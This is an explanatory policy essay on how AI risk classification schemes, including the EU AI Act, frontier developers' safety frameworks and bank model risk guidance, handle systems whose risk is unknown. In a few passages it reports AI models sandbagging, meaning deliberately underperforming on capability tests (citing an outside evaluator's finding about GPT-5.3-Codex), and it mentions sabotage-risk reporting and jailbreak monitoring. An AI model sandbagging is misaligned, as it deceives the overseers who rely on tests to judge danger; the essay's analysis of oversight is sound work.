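# How AI Risk Classification Should Treat Systems Whose Risk Is Unknown

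## What it means for a system's risk to be unknown

AI risk classification sorts AI systems into classes by the harm they could do and attaches duties to each class. When legislators, AI companies and banks write classification rules, they mostly assume that somebody knows, at least roughly, how harmful a system could be, but for many systems nobody does. The system may be untested, its test results may be unclear, or no useful test may exist. Which class such a system should hold in the meantime is an open question, and the designers of existing schemes have answered it in different ways, sometimes unintentionally.

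### What a risk class does

A risk class, which many authors call a "tier", determines which duties or safeguards apply to a system. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, describes tiers as categories of expected harm that commit a developer in advance to particular responses, from content filters up to halting development. Most of a tier's value comes from making this commitment in advance, because a company that has just found its model dangerous has strong reasons to argue about how it should respond.

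A system's risk class is based on a judgement about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but once somebody has assigned the class, the duties follow from the class alone. The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so the provider of a credit-scoring tool will have to run a risk management system for it, whether or not the judgement behind the class was a good one. Even when the people classifying a system have no evidence about its risk, the class they choose determines whether such duties apply.

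Three kinds of scheme classify AI systems by risk today. The AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, according to their capability.

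Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, write their own safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the practice to September 2023. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the EU now have legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) has published a companion document explaining how its practices correspond to them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks had become more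 complete but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

Banks have the oldest of the three habits. In model risk management, a bank keeps an inventory of the quantitative models it relies on, rates them, checks them and limits their use. American regulators issued joint guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model's rating depends on its "materiality", which means how much the bank's decisions depend on the output and what the bank uses the model for. A material model gets rigorous oversight, while the bank may do little more than list an immaterial one and watch for changes. The OCC, which supervises national banks, states in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance is not binding and that supervisors will not criticize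 a bank solely for ignoring it.

### Five ways a system can be unassessed

A system is unassessed when the evidence needed to choose its risk class is missing or inconclusive. Knowing why the evidence is missing helps, because different causes need very different remedies.

Sometimes a system's risk is unknown because nobody has decided what the system will be used for. A general-purpose chatbot can draft a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the ranking is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Testing can't settle whether the chatbot is high-risk, because that depends on a decision the provider or a customer has yet to make. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose counting high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose, and classifying the system as high-risk, if the provider presents it as broadly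 applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses.

In other cases the use is clear, but nobody has tested the system. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not already address, so somebody has to judge plausibility before testing starts. Suppose OpenAI distils a small model from a larger one by training it to imitate the larger one. If the larger model stayed below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. It may well release the small model based on the larger model's results and a forecast. That is often sensible, but nobody will have tested the small model itself for dangerous capabilities.

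Tests can also leave a system's risk unknown. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. The evaluation results made this capability credible but were too preliminary to establish it. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and kept testing. Astra's class remained unsettled for nearly four weeks, until OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the released model classified it as Critical on 3 September. Anthropic calls this kind of uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity".

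Risk is harder to determine when no valid test exists. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons among its "Research Categories", areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Basic weapon-design information is public, but the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified, and OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. A company could still test a model on nuclear physics, but it would have no good way to check whether a high score meant the model was dangerous.

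Finally, the scheme may have no category for the harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if researchers precisely measured a chatbot's unusual ability to shift political opinions, the chatbot would have no persuasion level under the framework. OpenAI addresses political manipulation outside the framework, through measures such as usage rules and investigations of misuse.

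### Unknown is neither low nor medium

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, states that being unable to measure a system's risk does not imply that the risk is high, or that it is low. Most classification schemes could use this principle.

People easily mistake unknown risk for low risk because a harmless model and a careless test can both lead to a finding of no danger. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, conclude that benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) all give only lower bounds on what a system can do. They expect elicitation, the effort to bring out the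 most a model can do, to be weak in most cases. OpenAI likewise treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound.

A medium rating is a finding about how much harm a system could do, so it should not serve as a compromise when the risk is unknown. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 100, and good tests place system A at about 50. System B could be at either 0 or 100, and nobody can tell which. If the two are equally likely, B's expected harm is also 50, but safeguards designed for 50 would be unnecessary if B is harmless and inadequate if it is dangerous.

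Even calling outcomes "equally likely" assumes too much, because it assigns them odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can put odds on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. A fire insurer with decades of claims data faces risk in his sense. By his definition, "unknown risk" is close to a contradiction, and regulators who use the term usually mean uncertainty. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) makes a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance in events themselves, which a probability describes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in measurement, and experts disagree about how to turn it into a probability. The paper's example of an event too rare or too far in the future to measure is the use of AI to create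 a bioweapon.

A small calculation shows how much room the disagreement leaves. Say a tester runs 100 trials and sees no harmful result.

- Someone who reads probability straight off the observed frequency puts the rate of harm at 0.
- A Bayesian who began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible gets 1/102, or about 1%.
- An assessor who prefers to err on the cautious side, and takes the upper end of a 95% confidence bound, solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 and gets about 3%.

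All three figures are arithmetically correct, so if the scheme sets its threshold at 2%, the system's class depends on which convention the assessor adopted. The figures also assume that the trials resemble real use, which nobody can vouch for when the threat is new.

Knight's distinction concerns odds on outcomes that people can already name. Some dangers have not occurred to anyone, and for these Wisakanto and colleagues use a grid that separates being aware of a risk from understanding it. Their examples, in simplified form, are these:

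| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand it** | Known known: a system games its training score in a way that testers can reproduce | Unknown known: theory covers an edge case, but current tests miss it |
| **Do not understand it** | Known unknown: trends point to a sudden gain in ability, of a kind nobody can specify | Unknown unknown: several factors combine into a failure nobody has imagined |

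Most of the five cases above are known unknowns. Somebody can name the missing fact, so a rule can require a test or set a deadline. The untested distilled model is partly an unknown known, and perhaps the least excusable case, since its flaws may be of a familiar kind that an existing test would catch. A rule can't require anything specific for unknown unknowns. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeated assessment and a generous margin in the risk estimate. Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers between tiers, matched to the likely measurement error and larger in the higher tiers. These buffers work well for borderline cases, but they can't be matched to measurement error if nobody has measured the system.

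### Why every scheme has to choose

If an assessor leaves a system's risk class blank, the system still goes on sale or stays in the laboratory, with or without safeguards, and in practice that amounts to a classification. The default class is the class a system holds until someone shows where it belongs. If a scheme's drafters have not chosen a default, the residual class becomes the default. This class is usually the lightest and covers everything the rules do not name.

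Gasiola and colleagues explain that the AI Act treats minimal risk as a residual category, which covers every system that fits no other level and imposes no mandatory requirements. A use that legislators never considered therefore gets the same label as systems that really are harmless. The Commission's draft guidelines would apply the opposite default to general-purpose systems whose providers leave their purpose open, classing them as high-risk. A use that the law does not mention would still be classed as minimal-risk.

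Company frameworks also have a residual class, though no company calls it that. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below High and recommend no further action if the model's automated test results stay under preset thresholds. Harms that fall outside the framework's categories never reach that step. American bank regulators explicitly left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) out of their 2026 guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their own governance to choose suitable controls. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI. Until they issue more guidance, banks have detailed advice for ordinary credit models but must choose their own default for chatbots.

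There are four main ways to set the default deliberately. A precautionary default puts an unassessed system in the high-risk class until evidence justifies a lower one. A proxy rule assigns the class based on something easy to observe, such as the computing power used in training or the purpose the provider declares. A provisional tier allows the system to be used under limits until a set date or event, but still requires evidence about its risk. Deferral leaves the system, or a whole technology, unclassified until people know more.

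## The view that unknown risk should count as high until disproved

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the new model needed them. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic did not claim to know the model was risky, but thought it was too close to the danger threshold to rule the risk out.

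Anthropic was applying a precautionary default, which is compatible with NIST's principle that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high. The risk class determines which safeguards apply while the risk is uncertain, and is not a prediction of the test results.

### Why the developer should bear the burden of proof

Supporters of this view would rather be too cautious while a system's risk is unknown, because a company can usually reverse excessive caution, but nobody can undo some harms. OpenAI tracks a danger under its Preparedness Framework only if, among other criteria, the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. A released pathogen fits that description, as do stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief can copy them and run the model without its maker's safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic announced that it might remove the new protections from Opus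 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

This premise also limits the argument's scope. A CV-sorting tool that turns away qualified applicants does real harm, but the employer can often find the error and reopen the applications. Placing untested hiring software in the high-risk class therefore requires a further reason, such as the number of people affected or how hard it is for them to notice the error.

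The developer also holds most of the evidence and can produce more of it more easily than anyone else. OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. An outside researcher who has only the public version can't run that test, and a regulator would first have to obtain access. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the necessary knowledge is classified, so a developer that had to prove its model harmless in that area would need evidence it can't lawfully produce.

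If regulators or the public had to prove danger, an untested system would stay in the low-risk class. The precautionary default instead treats a system as high-risk until its developer, who is usually best able to supply the evidence, shows otherwise. A low test score is not enough, because tests give only lower bounds on ability. The developer has to show that its testers would probably have found a dangerous ability if the model had it.

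Some critics accept all this but think the companies apply it far too weakly. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks for a series published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. They compare the frameworks with practice in older industries. Petroleum companies distinguish risks they have formally documented from risks they had not expected, and investigate accidents and near misses partly to document the unexpected ones. Nuclear plant operators understand their reactors well enough, and build in enough redundancy, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. The three argue that AI companies mostly list the dangers they can foresee and assume the rest are small enough to ignore.

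Their best example is persuasion. Anthropic's policy required a "compelling case" that no threat it had left unexamined carried substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that an estimate of low risk would justify leaving persuasion out, but a lack of understanding does not. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in how companies practise precaution. They apply the precautionary default only to dangers they understand well enough to set a threshold for, so a danger that nobody understands that well leaves the model with its baseline safeguards.

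The three documents the critics reviewed date from between December 2023 and March 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since. The critics also want much more than a stricter default. They argue that developers should estimate the total risk they impose on society and stop if it exceeds the benefits. They think frontier research is very likely to cause an extinction-level disaster, but point out that a reader can share their criticisms without sharing that belief.

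### How the rule-out standard works

The rule-out standard turns the precautionary default into a testing procedure. A system counts as below a threshold only if evidence rules out that it is above it. The clearest written version is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which applied until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All Anthropic models had at least ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that reached certain capability thresholds needed ASL-3. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

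The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. **Cheap tests.** The developer runs automated tests on relevant subjects, such as coding and science, to see whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed fully.
2. **A buffer.** The developer sets the trigger for further work below the threshold itself. Anthropic's trigger was an improvement equal to what four times as much training compute would bring, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.
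3. **A fuller assessment.** If the model reaches the trigger, the developer has to make a positive case that it is still safely below the threshold. Anthropic required a map of the likely threats, strong test evidence that the model lacked the skills, a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and a forecast of how results might change before the next round.
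4. **High safeguards if doubt remains.** If Anthropic could not make that case, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply ASL-3 and check that the model did not need ASL-4.

The buffer allows for changes after testing. Anthropic wanted it to be large enough that a moderately resourced group could not push the model over the threshold within months, whether the group stole the model or customised it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. It admitted that the effects of such changes were very hard to estimate. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company would use interim measures giving the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if it could not secure the weights, delete them.

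OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's procedures look similar except when evidence is lacking. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its main thresholds and sets alert thresholds to give early warning of them. OpenAI's precautionary wording is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document it published on 28 May 2026.

| Company | Early signal | When the evidence does not settle the matter |
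|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A gain worth four times the training compute, or six months of better techniques | The company acts as though the model has passed the threshold |
| OpenAI | Scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a threshold | The company has treated models as past a threshold it could not rule out |
| Google DeepMind | An alert that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment | The company assesses how close the model is and writes a response plan |

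Only Anthropic committed itself to classifying unknown risk as high. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets its Safety Advisory Group decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. The framework calls for a cautious estimate in one particular case. If a model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests, testers can use a conservative upper bound on its real ability. The companion document goes further, but OpenAI presents its treatment there of thresholds it had not ruled out as an example of the safety margins it has used, without promising to do the same again.

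Google DeepMind, by contrast, deems a model acceptable if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the framework's capability levels. An alert leads to closer study and, in most cases, new safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from a critical level, it may update the alert threshold instead. That is sensible when an early-warning test proves too easy, but it also allows the company to change the threshold after a model has crossed it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

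### What developers did when they could not exclude a threshold

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic knew that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did better on tests of acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Some outside testers told the company that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tried. Anthropic did not know whether the model would significantly help an attacker. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4, but said that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold.

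Under the ASL-3 safeguards, separate AI models monitored conversations in real time and blocked a small range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic let vetted users apply for exemptions, and it paid outside researchers for finding universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights, which are very large. Anthropic found more modest gains in Claude Sonnet 4, which did not approach the threshold, so the standard did not put every new model in the high class.

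OpenAI faced a similar question two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks using a web browser, a terminal and a user's connected files. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that it appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. SecureBio, an external biosecurity organisation, also tested it, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. OpenAI's threshold for High is that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this but treated it as High anyway, the first time it had done so in biology.

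The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as an example for other developers to follow.

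OpenAI published much more about its reasoning in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. A model is High in this category if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by running a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", one for each skill that OpenAI had found in past severe attacks: finding and exploiting advanced flaws, automating an attack from end to end, and doing so consistently. OpenAI reasons that a High model would have to pass all three, so failing any one rules High out, but passing them all doesn't prove that a model is High.

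GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three benchmarks. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it found a modified program on a server, worked out how the program functioned and used a flaw in it to take over the machine, without the hints earlier models had needed. But the simulated networks lacked the active defences and clutter of real ones, and another of the benchmarks covered only web applications. Irregular, an outside evaluator, also gave the model multi-stage attack challenges designed to be realistic, and it solved none. So OpenAI had good evidence that the model had several component skills, but conflicting evidence about whether it had the combined ability that OpenAI's threshold describes.

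OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of its riskier abilities to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page adds that it rerouted high-risk traffic to a less capable model. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only his post would think that OpenAI had measured a danger, when it had treated the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule the danger out. "Treating" models as High has since become routine, and OpenAI used the phrase again for its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, for both cybersecurity and biology.

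Outsiders can apply the standard too, but they can't put safeguards in place. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from seven developers and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow models require stronger protections and controlled release, while red models require suspending development, release or both. The biology and chemistry tests covered knowledge of hazardous substances and skills such as correcting laboratory procedures. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models were yellow, and said they would need to study the threats in more detail before claiming anything further.

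None of the 18 models was the laboratory's own, so it could not add the protections that a yellow rating calls for. Thirteen were open-source, and copies that people had already downloaded could not be recalled after a later rating. A precautionary class works best when the developer assigns it before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had safeguards ready when they chose the high class. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put its next most advanced model under enhanced protection whether or not testing was finished, and OpenAI had spent months building its cyber safeguards. These decisions are good evidence that the standard can work in practice, but weaker evidence that a company would hold back a finished product for lack of safeguards. OpenAI's restrictions on internal work with Astra in August 2026 come closer to such a case.

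### How much doubt counts

No finite set of tests can completely exclude a danger, so anyone who rules one out accepts some chance of being wrong. None of the three companies gives a number for that chance in its rule. The objection is that the developer then decides, case by case, how much doubt counts, and so sets the burden of proof wherever it wants.

How much testing is enough also depends on the missing number, the required confidence level. Suppose a model is over the threshold if it succeeds at a harmful task in at least 1% of attempts, and it fails every attempt the testers make. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of 100 harmless trials, the testers need 299 failures to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. They need 161 for 80% confidence and 459 for 99%.

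Real decisions can be just as sensitive. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the benchmark that OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement on the simulated networks was much larger, and OpenAI may well have been right to class the two models differently, but the consistency scores alone are not enough to justify that decision.

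The wording of Anthropic's policy gave the company the same freedom. The policy applied the high class when the company could not rule out a risk "to our satisfaction", and gave the final decision to the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy. On 10 February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and that doing so now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic nevertheless determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

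Doubt about biology put Opus 4 in the high class, while doubt about AI research left Opus 4.6 below the threshold with an extra report. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but Anthropic had not stated a level of doubt that would explain the difference. The company could also change what the high class required. In the month it activated ASL-3, it removed all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

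Defenders of the rule-out standard can reply that a developer does not need an exact confidence level if it leaves a wide enough margin. If a model has to stay well below the threshold, a moderate error in the tests will not let a dangerous model through. Scores fixed in advance also make it harder to reinterpret a result after seeing it. Publishing the reasoning adds some discipline, because outsiders can compare one decision with the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, explains each benchmark's weaknesses and includes Irregular's contrary result. The comparison of consistency scores above is possible only because OpenAI published them.

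Safety margins are difficult to use because somebody has to measure them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. OpenAI's governance document calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size, and Google DeepMind can adjust its margins.

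Even a generous margin could be too small if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about its capabilities, for instance in biology and chemistry. A low score from such a model is poor evidence of low ability. In the same system card, OpenAI used low scores to rule out High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that speed up AI research. Apollo's finding concerned other kinds of questions, so it does not show that those scores were wrong, but a developer relying on low scores should have to show that it checked for sandbagging.

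As a more direct remedy, Collman and colleagues propose that developers publish how often they expect their tests to miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one, what balance between those errors they accept, and how much risk they are willing to leave in place. They argue that a number that is partly a guess is still useful because people can criticise and update it. They suggest that Google DeepMind may have had a specific confidence level in mind when it wrote "we cannot rule out", and note that the company could easily state it.

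This would work better for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, testers can repeat an attack hundreds of times, so a developer could state today which success rate it has ruled out and with what confidence. In biology, much of the evidence comes from substitute tasks and experts' impressions, so a single percentage would mostly reflect somebody's opinion. A list of required evidence, like the one Anthropic used for its fuller assessment, gives outsiders more to check there. Under either remedy, the company that wants to release the model would still judge whether its own evidence is good enough, as it does under all three frameworks.

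## The view that a proxy should set the class, as in the EU AI Act

Under a proxy rule, a system can be classified without anyone knowing how dangerous it is. The class depends on a fact that outsiders can check, so the company that wants to release the model doesn't make the first decision.

The EU AI Act uses one proxy for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. A system is a product that people use, such as a recruitment tool, and the Act classes it mainly by its intended purpose. A general-purpose model is a trained component that many such products are built on, and the Act classes it mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

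### The case for proxies

A developer can estimate a proxy such as training compute before it trains the model. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, a provider can know that its model will cross the compute threshold before it does, because training a large model takes planning and the provider has to reserve computing power in advance. For the most common kind of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A company that plans to train 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens can work out before training starts that it will need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, but it can't test the model's knowledge of virology until training has produced a model.

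Proxies also take little work to check. A national authority could not audit every hiring tool on the European market for bias, but its staff can read each tool's marketing material to see what it is meant to do. Proxies also leave less room for dispute than test results do. OpenAI classed two of its coding models differently in cybersecurity partly because of a gap in test scores that could be chance. Two people who count the computation used in the same training run should get nearly the same number, provided they agree on what to count.

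Of the Act's two proxies, purpose is a better guide to risk than compute. A credit-scoring tool's purpose is part of what makes it risky, because the harm is that people are wrongly denied loans. Compute is only correlated with risk. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, but data and training methods also affect capability, and a capable model is not necessarily dangerous.

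A developer can choose a proxy more closely tied to the danger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, does this for biological weapons. It starts from Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers all took precautions because the models might have reached a dangerous level. Any model that scores about as well as these on substitute tests of biological skill is presumed to be in the same tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise. This is probably more accurate than counting operations, but it only works after someone has built and tested the model.

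### Purpose as the proxy for AI systems

Article 6 of the Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. The first concerns products that EU safety law already regulates under the statutes listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

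The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. Software that only assists users, optimises performance or automates a task for convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives examples from the Commission's draft guidelines. AI that recommends music in a toy is probably not a safety component, but a system that times lift doors may be one, even if its purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. The lift system's purpose no longer decides its classification, so someone has to judge what a failure would do.

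The other way into the high-risk class is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Legislators judged the risk of each use once, in the abstract, and their judgement applies to every system with that purpose. A CV-ranking tool is classed as high-risk whether or not anyone has tested it.

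Under Article 6(3), a listed system can still avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act sets out four situations in which this holds. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, does not qualify even in these situations. Osborne Clarke points out that systems for recruitment and credit assessment usually profile people in some way, so the exemption usually does not cover them.

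Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes how the draft guidelines would apply the exemption to hiring. A system that writes a job description from qualifications a human chose could be exempt, while one that generates the required qualifications would be high-risk. Pointing a recruiter to relevant data can count as preparation, but recommending a particular candidate does not, because the system then plays a "decisive role".

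Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Under Article 6(4), they must document the assessment before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. The Omnibus kept these duties and the registration rule in Article 49, but shortened the registration form in Annex VIII. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why they think it applies or list the countries where the system is on sale. The European Union justifies this as a way to reduce costs. The saving looks small, since providers must write the full assessment anyway, and outsiders can no longer read the summary of reasons, which was the part of the entry they could most easily criticise.

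Authorities can later overrule a provider's classification. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 80* page, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the authority finds that it is, the provider must bring the system into compliance. Providers who fail to do so, or who misclassified a system to avoid the requirements, face fines.

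A use that appears in neither annex falls into the residual class, which carries no duties except, in some cases, transparency rules such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Covering a danger in a ninth area would require new legislation, and until that passed, every system in the area would stay in the residual class.

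General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly because they have no single purpose, so paragraph 12 of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines presumes that a broadly marketed system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The presumption applies especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them, and the provider must state any limits concretely in all its documents.

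Vague descriptions therefore get a precautionary default, so a system whose provider does not mention hiring is put in the class for hiring. This is a sensible reading of the law, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider's own materials specify. It is not yet settled, because the guidelines are non-binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still refers to the draft.

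### Compute as the proxy for general-purpose models

The Commission treats 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or audio. Providers of such models have to keep technical documentation and meet a few other basic duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

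Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These would be hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Article 52, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* page, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses that threshold or the provider learns that it will.

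This is a rebuttable presumption. Along with the notification, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the model stays in the class.

The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists under Article 90. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act and how many people use it. Some of these are proxies too. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. After six months, a provider with new reasons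 can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

Article 92 lets the Commission test models itself, with access to the model and even its source code. It may do so to check whether a provider is meeting its duties, if the provider's documents are not enough to tell. It may also investigate systemic risks this way, but only in models that are already in the systemic-risk class.

The two routes differ most in who gets to correct the proxy:

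| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy** | The purpose the provider describes | More than 10^25 operations in training |
| **Moving down** | The provider exempts itself, and an authority may check later | The provider argues its case, and the Commission decides |
| **Moving up** | The Commission adds a whole category of use to Annex III | The Commission designates a single model |
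| **If the proxy is not triggered** | Minimal risk, sometimes with transparency duties | The basic duties for general-purpose models |

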